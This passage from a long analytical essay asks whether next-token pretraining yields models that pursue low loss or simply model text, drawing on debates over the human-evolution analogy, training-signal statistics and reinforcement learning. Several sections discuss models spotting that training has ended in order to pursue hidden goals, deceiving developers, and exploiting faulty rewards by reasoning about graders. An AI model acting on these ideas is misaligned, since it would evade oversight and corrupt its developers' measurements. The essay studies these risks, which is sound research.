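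In pretraining, a model gains nothing by favouring A. Reporting 0.9 for A raises the expected loss on that token from 0.693 to 1.204 nats, and the loss on later tokens does not change, because the model's prediction does not affect which token comes next. If the model's own choices became part of the text, choosing A 90 percent of the time would reduce the expected loss over the next ten tokens from 3.47 to 0.69 nats. An agent that maximised its long-run accuracy would then favour A. A data-modeller would not, and neither would a loss-seeker that minimised only the loss on the present token.

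The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pretraining "consequence-blind" because the documents don't depend on what the model predicts. This is less clear when developers train on text that language models have written or influenced. A model's predictions still don't change the documents already collected to train it, but its output may end up in a later model's training data, and a model may have to predict text that resembles its own. The post leaves open how this affects what training favours.

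Ordinary training encourages a model to prepare for later predictions, which is easy to confuse with steering the text. A language model processes a whole passage at once, and its calculations at one position can use results from earlier positions, so gradient descent adjusts the earlier calculations partly to improve later predictions. For example, the next word after "The Eiffel Tower" is almost certainly "is", but the post cites research in which models had already begun to retrieve facts about the tower, such as its location. A model with limited capacity may predict the present token slightly less well because it is also preparing for later ones.

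The post describes informal experiments on this kind of preparation. The researchers trained four ordinary models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and four matching models in which they blocked the gradients that let later predictions shape earlier calculations. Blocking the gradients made little difference to the smallest model but hurt performance more as size increased. The post gives no figures and warns readers not to treat the results as strong evidence. If the results are correct, useful preparation matters more as models grow, so sacrificing a little accuracy for the sake of later tokens doesn't show that a model aims at low loss. Better evidence would be a model that represents A and B as equally likely but still assigns A a higher probability because A makes the text easier to predict.

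### Behaviour when no training is under way

After deployment, usually no loss is computed. A data-modeller would still estimate what its source of text contains. A loss-seeker that wanted only an actual low loss, and knew that none was being measured, would have no reason to prefer one output to another. An instrumental loss-seeker might change its behaviour more, because it would no longer need to predict well to avoid modification and could pursue its real goal.

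A model would first have to recognise that training had ended. Exact duplicates might be a clue, since developers would have removed them from the training data. If a user pasted in the press release about the bridge, a model that had already seen it in training and knew that duplicates were removed might infer that it was no longer in training.

Even a marked change in behaviour would not show whether a model aims at low loss, because data-modellers can differ in how they extend their cameras to new situations. Given a prompt that claims to be a newspaper article from 2040, a model whose camera is a set of websites from 2015 to 2022 might treat the article as fiction published in those years. A general inductor might infer that its text now comes from a different source and predict a real article from 2040. Their outputs would differ even though neither has a goal about its loss.

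A loss-seeker might also behave the same way when it is no longer being trained. The version that Hubinger and colleagues describe always predicts what the training set would contain if the model were in training, so after deployment it would give the same output as a data-modeller that tracked the same training set.

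## Human evolution as evidence about what training produces

A loss-seeker and a data-modeller score almost the same in ordinary pretraining, so people on several sides of the debate have looked for a comparable process that has already produced a mind with familiar motives, and most of them have chosen human evolution.

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves than rival genes do. Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism spreads its genes, counting copies in relatives as well as in offspring. A child carries on average half of a person's genes and a niece a quarter, so helping a sister raise two extra children adds as much to a person's fitness as having one extra child.

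The unfinished forum essay *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk* explains that, in the analogy between evolution and training, an organism's genes correspond to a network's parameters and its ancestors' environment corresponds to the training data. Fitness corresponds to low loss. Selection for fitness produced people who want food, sex and status, and who use contraception to have sex without having children.

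### Squirrels and sugar

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude from this history that a trained model will not want its training objective, and that what it wants instead will be hard to foresee. They explain their reasoning in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to. To hoard them in order to pass on its genes, it would need to understand winter, eating, mating and the links between them, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any such brain could evolve. Selection therefore favoured the urge, which was much easier to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent similarly strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour at the time.

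Their example of an unforeseen result is the human taste for sugar. Sweetness used to be a sign of nutrition, and nutrition helped people reproduce, so liking sweet things indirectly improved reproductive fitness. Now that people can manufacture food, the tastiest foods available are unhealthy.

The claim about foresight needs more support than the claim about wanting. Anyone who knew what our ancestors ate could probably have guessed that they would like sugar, though perhaps not music. Yudkowsky and Soares explain human tastes after the fact, which doesn't show how well a forecaster would have done. They also observe that current chatbots have learned to do whatever earns a user's approval, and say theorists had predicted this for decades, so at least that drive was foreseeable.

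Both conclusions also assume that the trained system wants something. Animals have to act to stay alive, so if a squirrel doesn't want fitness, we can reasonably ask what it wants instead. But a language model in pretraining only has to output probabilities, so if it doesn't want low loss, it may model data without wanting anything.

### The analogy applied to next-token prediction

Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) uses evolution to answer people who say that language models are "just" next-token predictors. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, but someone doing a sum thinks about the numbers, not about how a correct answer might help them have children. A monk can even use his brain to choose celibacy. Alexander argues that next-token prediction likewise shaped language models, but that their computations are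 not about predicting the next token.

His example from inside a model is Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters in the current line as positions along spirals in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the spirals. Such a mechanism for counting characters would be expected if training strengthens computations that carry information about the text. But this is only one mechanism, and because some human thoughts are about having children, the comparison allows that some of a model's computations may be about its loss.

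Alexander admits that his analogy mixes two levels. He compares evolution to the AI companies, which design the learning process, and pretraining to the learning in a brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to reduce the errors. If that theory is right, the closest human parallel to a pretrained model is a person who has learned from prediction errors. People do not seem to want low prediction error, since they pay to see films with surprising endings. This evidence is only suggestive, because brains also learn from reward, and people may be unaware of much of what drives them.

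The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, also compare language models to products of evolution. They criticize the "gene's-eye view" that genes are the only units selection acts on. They argue that this view leaves out the organisms whose success or failure determines which genes survive, and that describing a model as a next-token predictor similarly leaves out the structure it has learned for building sentences and paragraphs.

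Grzankowski and colleagues also point to a formal connection between selection and simple reinforcement learning. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of two types, and one type leaves four offspring for every three the other leaves. After seven generations, the fitter type makes up 88 percent of the population. The same arithmetic describes a learner that strengthens each of two responses in proportion to its payoff, if we treat the types' shares of the population as the probabilities of the responses. A type can spread this way without representing its payoff. However, Grzankowski and colleagues are concerned with how to explain what models do, not with whether models want low loss.

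### People who know what fitness is

A language model's training text includes descriptions of cross-entropy loss, so its nearest human equivalent is someone who has studied biology, understands what shaped the human mind, and could plan to maximize fitness. Squirrels are a poor test of what a capable language model would aim for, because they have no concept of fitness. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that no human had one before the twentieth century either.

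Hardly anyone aims at genetic fitness. This is the most useful part of the analogy, because humans can know about the selection process and can plan in general, the two abilities that the convergence argument relies on. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares uses thought experiments to show how little people care about fitness as such. Someone who aimed at fitness would agree to have their enjoyment of beautiful scenery replaced with a mechanical calculation that served their fitness better. They would mourn if their children chose to move their minds into computers and leave their genomes behind. They would also think it wonderful to die now and have their atoms turned into a machine that did nothing but promote their genes.

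These cases work much like the test of changing a model's beliefs about its scoring program. They separate fitness from the things that usually accompany it, so we can see which one the person follows. Soares makes the modest claim that people trade fitness off against other values. He distinguishes this from his more controversial view that a future run by an AI that cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness would not be particularly good. Only the modest claim bears on whether a model would want low loss.

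One commenter pointed out that a man who wanted to spread his genes should be eager to donate to a sperm bank, yet sperm banks have to pay their donors. Another commenter had looked into this and found it less conclusive than it seems, because the banks accept only 1 to 10 percent of applicants, customers pass over many of the men accepted, and the rules about abstinence make it harder to find a partner. But few men have even had their sperm tested, which is hard to explain if many of them aim at fitness.

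Quintin Pope objected that selection could not have made people value fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of fitness to which a mutation could attach a desire. On this view, the behaviour of modern biologists shows what happens when someone learns about fitness after selection has formed their motives. A language model, however, learns about loss during training, when gradient descent could still make that concept influence its output.

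James Payor replied that ancestral humans did have some sense of the number of their descendants and the power of their families, and that he values some of these things himself. Pope agreed that people are more likely to value such things than fitness itself, and thought this supported his argument. Both may be right. Selection seems to have given people some desire for goals close to fitness that they could already conceive of, but it did not make those goals override comfort, curiosity or status. Pope's objection therefore weakens the evidence from people who have studied biology, but does not turn it into evidence that a model would adopt its loss as a goal.

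### Whether selection will catch up

Some readers of Soares's post thought he was judging an unfinished process. Shoshannah Tekofsky argued that sexual desire used to be a good proxy for having offspring, and that contraception changed this too recently for selection to respond. She expects that in a few generations, the people alive will be descended from those who wanted children regardless of their sex drive. Another commenter, tailcalled, agreed that in the long run selection should favour people who aim at fitness directly, but added that such people are a small minority now.

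Selection could take centuries to make the desire for as many descendants as possible common. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of people have this desire and raise three children each, everyone else raises two, and children always share their parents' attitude. The ratio of this minority to everyone else starts at 1:99 and grows by half each generation, so the minority becomes the majority after 12 generations, or about 300 years. If children inherited the attitude only weakly, this would take much longer. Biologists have had the concept of inclusive fitness only since the 1960s, or for two to three generations.

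Paul Christiano made a related claim in the discussion of *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner had remarked that selection had not produced creatures that pursue fitness. Christiano accepted that people don't effectively maximize fitness, but he thought that they have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren and that further selection would strengthen this desire.

This prediction is plausible for people, because in a world with contraception, someone who wants many descendants will probably have more of them. It is harder to apply to pretraining. A large training run has far more steps than there have been human generations since the 1960s, but extra steps would not strengthen a desire for low loss if that desire never improved a prediction.

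Further selection might also fail to produce people who aim at fitness itself. Tekofsky said she knew people who make all their major decisions with the quality and number of their offspring in mind. Rob Bensinger suggested a test: if poor children grow up to have more children of their own, a parent who aimed at fitness would seriously consider raising many poor children with few options. A parent repelled by the idea would be aiming at something else, such as a large and happy family. Turner pointed out that even the target is unclear, because the history of selection fits "spread your genome" and "spread the patterns that make you up, in any medium" equally well. The two goals would lead to different choices only in cases like that of the children who leave their genomes behind, which no ancestor faced.

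### Whether selection favoured fitness or particular traits

Kaj Sotala rejects the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he imagines breeding moths to be lighter in color. One gene has a light version and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. From 100 moths, the breeder lets all 36 with two light copies breed, three quarters of the 48 with one of each, and half of the 16 with two dark copies. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

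| Version of the gene | Copies before | Copies passed on | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder is selecting for light moths, and the two fitness values measure how strongly. Whatever trait the breeder preferred would end up with the highest fitness, so it would be odd to say that the breeder is selecting for fitness and that this happens to favour lightness. Sotala notes that the equations stay the same if birds do the selecting. Selection favoured dark moths when soot darkened the trees near English factories, and light ones again when the air became cleaner. He concludes that evolution has no single target and that fitness measures the strength of selection for whatever trait is currently useful.

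Scholars have not settled this question either. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four major definitions of fitness and argues that fitness can measure the intensity of selection under each of them. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler describes two kinds of definition that have coexisted for decades. One makes selection depend on differences in fitness, and the other makes it depend on a trait's causal role.

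Sotala also denies that modern people have abandoned what selection favoured. He thinks selection gave people a mixture of desires, including a desire for children, which they weigh differently in different conditions. People have long limited how many children they have. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, because children are a burden to them for longer. Yet in a 2022 survey he cites, 78 percent of people either had children or wanted them. If selection for caring about children produced people who still care about them, he argues, then a model trained on one constant objective should be even more likely to keep doing what training favoured.

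One critic replied that the traits in Sotala's examples are not arbitrary. Birds eat the moths they can see, so in both periods selection favoured moths that survived and reproduced. Another commenter made the same point about fur. If a species moves between cold and warm places, we can say that selection favours long fur and then short fur, or that it favours "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur" throughout. With enough such conditions, the second description would amount to saying that selection favours fitness. These replies make the dispute look partly like one about wording. The same process favoured both the traits and the fitness they brought, and we can't infer from either description what the resulting mind wants.

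Sotala then separated two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts that once a process has created a motive, the motive keeps operating even where it no longer has its original effect. He rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect a trained AI to depart catastrophically from its training goal. His critic answered that the version Sotala accepts is enough, because some drives are too abstract to specify any particular action. People eradicated smallpox out of altruism, curiosity and fear of death, which are very old motives, but nobody could have tried to eradicate it before they understood the disease. Sotala thought that people in the distant past would have found the motive familiar.

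Sotala's optimism does not support expecting loss-seekers. A model that keeps doing what pretraining favoured would keep predicting text, as a data-modeller does. His view of fitness also fits the account of credit assignment quite well. For the sentence about France, one could say that the training step favours "Paris" and that the slope of −0.4 measures how strongly.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution did not fail to align humans with fitness, because there are vastly more copies of human genes than of a typical great ape's. A commenter on Soares's post had already noted that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others in the same population, whatever that population's size. Even if the total number of copies were the right measure, a high total would not show that humans aim at fitness, only that they score well on it.

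### Learning within a lifetime

Pope thinks evolution is the wrong comparison because it shapes human values only indirectly. Natural selection changes the genes that build a brain's learning process and reward system, and the brain then forms its values by learning during a person's life. Gradient descent directly changes the network that makes the predictions. He considers human learning the more relevant analogy, especially since developers train AI systems to imitate humans. Payor thinks the difference is smaller because gradient descent can't adjust a model's values separately and, like evolution, favors results regardless of how they come about.

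Steven Byrnes drew the same distinction in reply to Christiano, asking why anyone would bring up inclusive fitness in a discussion of reinforcement learning. He thinks the reward that trains a human brain is some complicated combination of hunger, sex, friendship and other things that doesn't include fitness, so the question is whether people want that reward.

It is less clear whether people aim at reward than whether they aim at fitness. Many people refuse to try addictive drugs because they foresee that the reward would change what they want, which suggests that they value other things more, but people also become addicts. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a learning algorithm that keeps adjusting an agent's motives to match the reward it can expect more closely, until the agent exploits errors in how its designers specified the reward. If human learning works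 like this, the way people learn within a lifetime is some evidence that trained agents will seek reward.

Christiano doubted that the human case is much evidence either way. He did not think reward learning could account for the details of people's fear of death or their desire for their children to succeed. If such motives have other sources, the fact that people don't simply pursue reward is weak evidence about a system trained only on reward. Byrnes agreed that reward is not the only influence on people's goals, though he thought its influence was outsized. He also cautioned that a complicated brain could still be a reinforcement learner, just as a program for training a reinforcement learner contains much other code.

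The unfinished essay against Yudkowsky's analogy also argues that brains can repeat a computation more easily than language models can. Genes build neurons that fire again and again, so one mutation can create a process that repeatedly generates options and compares them. A typical language model uses each of its weights only once in producing a token, so it would need separate copies of the same machinery in different layers to repeat a step. This is a reason to think that training will less easily produce a model that searches for the output with the lowest loss. It does not rule out a loss-seeker, because a model could aim at low loss without searching.

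### How much one case can show

Human evolution is a counterexample to the claim that a process which selects for something must produce a mind that wants it. None of the objections to comparing evolution with training changes this. Sotala's objection comes closest, but he accepts that motives can persist after they stop having their original effects.

Human evolution doesn't show how often selection produces minds that want something other than what it favoured. Billions of people share one evolutionary history, so they amount to a single trial. Other animals add little evidence, since they can't understand fitness well enough to adopt it as a goal. If half of all such processes produced minds that wanted what selection had favoured, there would have been an even chance of the result we see in humans.

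## How next-token loss differs from genetic fitness as a training signal

Human evolution is good evidence about pretraining only if the two processes are alike in relevant ways. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the comparison to next-word prediction. A model's own objective would need to match the training objective only on the training data, just as a cat-and-dog classifier could learn to label white animals as dogs if this worked on its training pictures.

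How much room this leaves for a different objective depends on the training signal. Next-token loss differs from fitness in several ways:

| Feature | Genetic fitness | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One noisy outcome per life | A graded error on every token |
| Route | Selection changes a genome, which builds a brain | Gradient descent changes the parameters that compute the prediction |
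| Knowledge | Our ancestors had no concept of fitness | The training text describes loss functions |
| Reference | Depends on rivals and surroundings | Depends on a fixed text |
| Ending | Selection continues | Pretraining stops |
| Distance | Food and sex lead to descendants years later | The loss scores the prediction itself |

These are facts about the two processes, with a few qualifications, but what they imply about a model's motives is mostly conjecture about how networks learn.

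### How often the signal arrives

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and other media in batches of 100.6 million tokens. That works out to about 447,000 updates, each combining the errors from a whole batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens and a maximum batch of 94.4 million for an earlier model, which implies at least 349,000 updates. The error at each position is also detailed, since with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, for example, the program computes 128,000 slopes for a single prediction.

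A human life provides far less information. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, estimates that natural selection could gain only a handful of bits per generation from our ancestors, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If each couple had four children and two survived to become parents, choosing half of the candidates would provide only one bit per survivor, even if survival depended entirely on genes. Sexual reproduction can raise the limit by letting selection act on many genes at once, but survival also depends on luck.

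Fitness is a noisy signal too. Suppose people have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and a certain gene adds an average of 0.02 children. You would need to average over about 5,000 lives for the random error to be as small as the gene's effect. Now suppose a computation in a language model lowers the loss by an average of 0.001 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across tokens. The same precision would require 10,000 tokens, and one DeepSeek batch contains 10,000 times as many. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the real advantage is smaller, though still enormous.

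Pretraining can therefore respond to much smaller benefits than selection can. This strengthens the convergence argument if reasoning about loss improves predictions even slightly. But if such reasoning makes predictions slightly worse by taking up computation, the same sensitivity helps gradient descent remove it.

If the reasoning has no effect at all, weight decay has plenty of time to erase it, which strengthens the atrophy argument against loss-seekers in that case. DeepSeek set weight decay to 0.1 for many of the model's parameters and kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, at 0.00026 for most of the first 28 trillion tokens. Multiplied together, these numbers give the fraction by which a parameter shrinks at each step, 0.0026 percent. A parameter subject only to weight decay would have lost more than 99.9 percent of its size by the end of that period. Natural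 selection has no such routine shrinkage, though random mutations eventually disable genes that an organism doesn't use.

### Changing a genome and changing a network

The human genome's 3 billion DNA bases take up about 750 megabytes at two bits each. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining data of the open language model Olmo 7B at 23.7 terabytes (5.93 trillion tokens at four bytes each), which is more than 31,000 times the size of the genome. The network can't store all of that data, since its 7 billion parameters take up only 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, but that is still nearly 19 times as much as the genome can hold.

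Yudkowsky and Soares think natural selection favours simple solutions more strongly than gradient descent does, because selection has to fit everything into the genome. Their example is friendship. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were simpler than genes that encoded a complete guide to lying. A model trained by gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it may not need any general motive behind them.

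In prediction, this would favour a collection of predictive habits over a model that aims at low loss. However, Olmo's training data are about 1,700 times larger than its parameters, so it can't have a separate habit for every passage and has to learn some general rules. Those rules could be about the world, such as how to work out what a witness could have seen, rather than about the loss.

The number of successive steps a network can perform also limits what it can learn. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it performs roughly 500 steps per token. Their "wild guess" is that such a model consists mostly of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structures. If deciding to lower its loss took ten of these steps, the decision would use 2 percent of them, compared with 0.1 percent in Carlsmith's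 calculation. A model that writes out its reasoning can perform many more steps, but in pretraining it has to predict each token without writing anything first.

Gradient descent is also much better than mutation at finding useful changes. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classifies it as cumulative selection on a network's parameters, but notes the objection that the gradient directs the variation. A reader of *Optimisation*, an essay that contrasts selected behaviour with behaviour guided by predictions, objected that gradient descent has no pool of competing candidates. Another reader replied that one can see it as choosing among all possible small steps.

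In a network with 7 billion parameters, a small random change typically changes the loss by only about 1/84,000 as much as a gradient step of the same length. The factor is one over the square root of the number of parameters, and half of the random changes raise the loss. Evolution may have failed to produce people who wanted fitness because the right mutations never occurred. Gradient descent doesn't depend on chance mutations. This strengthens the convergence argument, but only where a small step towards loss-seeking would lower the loss, because otherwise the gradient provides no direction towards it.

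### Knowing about the objective during training

The forum essay *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* considers knowledge the most important difference between evolution and AI training. It shares Quintin Pope's reasoning that selection could not make our ancestors desire something they had no concept of. A language model already has concepts such as kindness, and the essay suggests that further training could strengthen their influence.

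The essay is about training models to have good values, but the same reasoning applies to loss. If one token in 100,000 came from text about loss functions, a DeepSeek batch would contain about 1,000 such tokens, so the concept would keep appearing throughout pretraining. This is probably the difference that most supports the view that a model could come to aim at low loss.

A commenter replied that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the count with other people's. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have been a very good substitute for wanting fitness, yet people did not evolve to plan their lives around it. The commenter felt slightly happier imagining a couple of grandchildren than none, but found the idea of 100 worse, partly because of a fondness for calm and comfort. The essay's author answered that having the concept would not have been enough. People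 would also have had to act on it and succeed, and genes would have had to be able to strengthen the tendency.

The commenter suggested several reasons why selection did not produce such a motive:

- Thinking about how each action affected future grandchildren took too much time.
- People weren't intelligent enough to plan that far ahead.
- Selection had to adapt motives that already existed.
- The genome affects a person's goals in such a complicated way that some goals may be very hard for mutations to reach.

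Long-term planning isn't an obstacle in pretraining, because the model can lower its loss on the next token without considering anything later. The complicated relation between genes and goals is also less of a problem, since a network's parameters affect its computations much more directly. But limited computation and the reuse of existing machinery could still be obstacles. The commenter expected AI training to produce imperfect proxies too, though perhaps slightly less than evolution did.

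The commenter thought that a person who cared only about the number of grandchildren would have had more of them. But wanting low loss wouldn't improve the predictions of a model that already reports its best estimate of the next token. Learning about the objective during training therefore removes an obstacle to seeking low loss but doesn't provide a reason to seek it.

A model can also use knowledge about training to improve its predictions without applying that knowledge to itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model could predict what a person who understood the model's situation would write, even if the model did not understand that the situation was its own. They expect the model to eventually understand its own place in the world, once that becomes the most efficient remaining way to improve its predictions.

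### A fixed text and a final step

A gene that leaves three copies of itself spreads if its rivals leave two and becomes rarer if they leave four. Rivals also change each other's surroundings. A plant that grows a trunk gets more light by shading its neighbours, but once they all have trunks, the advantage disappears and each plant still has to maintain its trunk. In pretraining, if the next token is "Paris", a model that gives it a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 nats on that token, whatever other models predict.

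Competition may have favoured people who could work out afresh what would bring them food, allies or mates as their rivals changed. That is a conjecture about human evolution, but training on a fixed text clearly doesn't reward a model for working out afresh what the program will score well. This difference favours the data-modeller.

The pretraining objective can change during training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes an additional loss for predicting tokens further ahead, which had a weight of 0.3 for most of training and 0.1 near the end. Changing this weight affects how much of the network's capacity goes to each task, but it doesn't change which probabilities would minimize the next-token loss, so the model still doesn't need to keep track of the scoring rule.

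Selection on people also continues, so a desire for many descendants could still spread. Developers stop pretraining after a chosen number of tokens, and the last updates are often small. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its main value. The last 5 trillion tokens were 11 percent of the data but accounted for only about 1.4 percent of the learning rate summed over all steps.

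A model that began to apply its knowledge of training to itself only at this stage would have little opportunity to develop a new motive from it. But small updates can still matter, and the loss often falls noticeably when developers lower the learning rate. Because training ends early, it also has less chance to correct mistaken proxies, and any that remain at the last step stay in the model unless later training removes them. Olmo 7B, for example, trained on another 150 billion tokens after its main pretraining stage, and developers often go on to train models on quite different objectives.

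### Predicting people and being shaped as they were

Evolution shaped the motives of the people who wrote most of the training text, but in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model is unlikely to acquire those motives by learning to predict what people write. They imagine an actress who learns to predict everything each drunk in a particular bar will say. Learning this doesn't make her drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, drunkenness would only get in the way, for example by making her confuse one drunk with another.

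People often predict someone's anger by imagining being angry themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works because people share a basic brain structure, which a language model lacks. Natural selection favoured ancestors who kept friends and raised children, whereas gradient descent favours computations that predict what people write about such things. These tasks are different, but it is a conjecture that a network would learn the second without acquiring anything like the motives that helped our ancestors with the first.

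The training text also describes people who want high scores, such as students who learn only what will be on the exam. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a model could predict these students without wanting a high score itself. That would make it less likely that a model comes to aim at low loss by copying a motive from its text.

It is a weaker argument against loss-seeking in general. Drunkenness would impair the actress's predictions, but a desire to predict well would not, and she presumably has one. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't conclude that a language model has no motives. They think its humanlike behaviour is a mask, with something unknown and not very human behind it.

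### Correcting the proxies

Eating too much sugar may harm a person only decades later, and selection responds only if the person or their relatives leave fewer descendants. A taste for sugar can therefore remain common for many generations after it stops being useful. In pretraining, the loss scores the prediction itself, so gradient descent can begin to correct a proxy the first time the proxy gets a token wrong.

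Suppose a model aims at grammatical text and considers 1,000 continuations of "The capital of France is" equally grammatical. It gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001, so its loss is 6.91 nats and the slope of the loss with respect to the "Paris" logit is −0.999, close to the limit of −1. This is why Hubinger and colleagues expect such proxies to eventually lose out to actual prediction. They think the task is simple enough for more training to close the gap.

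A proxy that failed only once in a billion tokens would still fail 45,000 times in a run of 45 trillion, giving training many opportunities to correct it. The proxies most likely to survive are those whose errors are even rarer, add very little to the loss, or occur only on text unlike the training data. For example, the rule that white animals are dogs would survive if the training pictures contained no white cats. Pretraining scores predictions directly, but the claim that this will remove every important proxy is a conjecture about how well gradient descent works on a network of limited size.

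If the conjecture is right, a model's behaviour should fit its training objective much more closely than human behaviour fits genetic fitness, but that would not by itself show that the model has low loss as a goal. People want food and sex, so correcting those proxies for fitness would mean changing what people want, whereas correcting a language model's proxies may only change its stored knowledge. Gradient descent could replace the aim of writing grammatically with an aim of predicting well, or it could strengthen the recall of "Paris" until the aim of writing grammatically no longer affected the output. The "actual prediction" that Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour could come from an agent that minimizes its loss or from a predictive model of the world.

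The training signal is frequent and changes the parameters directly, both of which should help a model fit its training text closely. A model that fits closely makes few errors that a desire for low loss could help it correct, which is a difficulty for anyone who expects training to produce a loss-seeker.

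## Whether prediction loss is a less natural goal than reinforcement-learning reward

A desire for low loss can add little to a model that already fits its training text closely. A desire for reward may add more, although the two kinds of training change a network by almost the same rule. In policy-gradient learning, the basic form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model draws a token from its own probabilities, a grader scores the result, and the training program makes that token more likely in proportion to the reward. The two updates are:

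prediction: change in parameters = η × ∇ ln p(token in the text)

policy gradient: change in parameters = η × R × ∇ ln p(token the model chose)

Here η is the step size, R is the reward, and ∇ is the slope with respect to every parameter. The policy-gradient update becomes the prediction update if R is always 1 and the text, instead of the model, supplies each action (the next token). Next-token training is therefore a form of policy-gradient learning.

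The sentence about the capital of France shows what changes when the model has to choose for itself. The model again gives "Paris" 0.6, "Lyon" 0.3 and "located" 0.1, and a step of size 1 changes the logits as follows:

| Update | Paris | Lyon | located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the text contains "Paris" | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Policy gradient: the model chooses "Paris", reward 1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
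| Policy gradient: the model chooses "Lyon", reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy gradient: the model chooses "Lyon", reward −1 | +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

Rewarding "Paris" has the same effect as training on text that contains it, but a reward of zero for "Lyon" changes nothing. A penalty lowers the probability of "Lyon" and raises those of the other tokens in proportion to their existing values, so the wrong token "located" gains too. A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.001 would need about 1,000 attempts on average to produce it once, whereas the text supplies it immediately.

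The two kinds of training also lead to different behaviour when the text is uncertain. If 70 percent of documents continue with A and 30 percent with B, prediction training settles at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for choosing the token that the document contains, choosing A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while always choosing A earns 0.7. Prediction training only requires the model to estimate the probabilities, but reward training also requires it to turn that estimate into the choice with the highest expected reward, which depends on what the grader rewards.

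### When training supplies only a score

A score at the end of a long task contains very little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that models trained on long chains of reasoning around the time of OpenAI's o1 gained less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. A predictor with an average loss of 1.20 nats (1.73 bits) per token receives about 17,000 bits of correction from the same number of tokens, though some of this is noise.

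When scores are so uninformative, it helps to know in advance what the grader will accept. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, which the government renamed from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back to Astana in 2022. A model that knows this but thinks the answer key has a 75 percent chance of dating from 2020 should expect a reward of 0.25 for "Astana" and 0.75 for "Nur-Sultan". It can therefore expect more reward if it considers the answer key as well as the facts about Kazakhstan.

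A predictor could face the same uncertainty about an undated document. If there is a 75 percent chance that someone wrote it in 2020, the predictor should give "Nur-Sultan" a probability of about 0.75, which is simply a good estimate of the text. Pretraining scores the predictor against the document itself, so modelling what determines the score is the same as modelling the text. In reinforcement learning, the grader's score can differ from how well the model did the task, and a model that represents both the task and the grader has an advantage when that happens.

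*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) bases its argument about risk partly on this gap. It predicts that models will knowingly exploit faulty rewards once they develop situational awareness. Some evidence fits this prediction. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that one model in reinforcement learning seemed to reason about its grader, or something like it, in almost all environments.

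### How much a predictor gains from knowing its situation

Hubinger and colleagues called situational awareness "only minimally relevant" to pretraining performance while arguing about when deception becomes possible. A model can't deceive its developers about its goals until it understands its situation, so they thought deception could remain impossible for much longer in pretraining than in other kinds of training. Wheaton goes further, arguing that most internet text contains nothing that would let a model work out that it is a model in training, and that learning this would not help it predict such text.

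Jacob Pfau objected that stricter data filtering makes knowledge of the filter more useful, which counts directly against Wheaton's claim. Pfau also thought that Hubinger and colleagues' position conflicted with their concern about what they call anthropic capture, where a predictor that considers every possible source for its text might conclude that the text comes from a simulation. A model that considers where its inputs come from is already reasoning about its own situation, so it is odd to worry about anthropic capture while expecting situational awareness to bring little benefit.

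Hubinger did not answer the point about simulations, but he granted that situational awareness brings some benefit in pretraining and more in reinforcement learning. As one example of the benefit, he said that understanding how AI companies' systems work helps a model predict what the companies will do. He added that the risk of deception depends heavily on when in training a model comes to understand the training process.

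Pretraining and reinforcement learning differ in how often they can reward self-knowledge. Pretraining rewards it in the few documents where it helps to predict the text, while reinforcement learning can reward it whenever the model has to decide what to do.

### Thinking about the future and caring about it

People often call next-token prediction "myopic", or short-sighted, because the program scores only one token at a time. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three meanings of the word:

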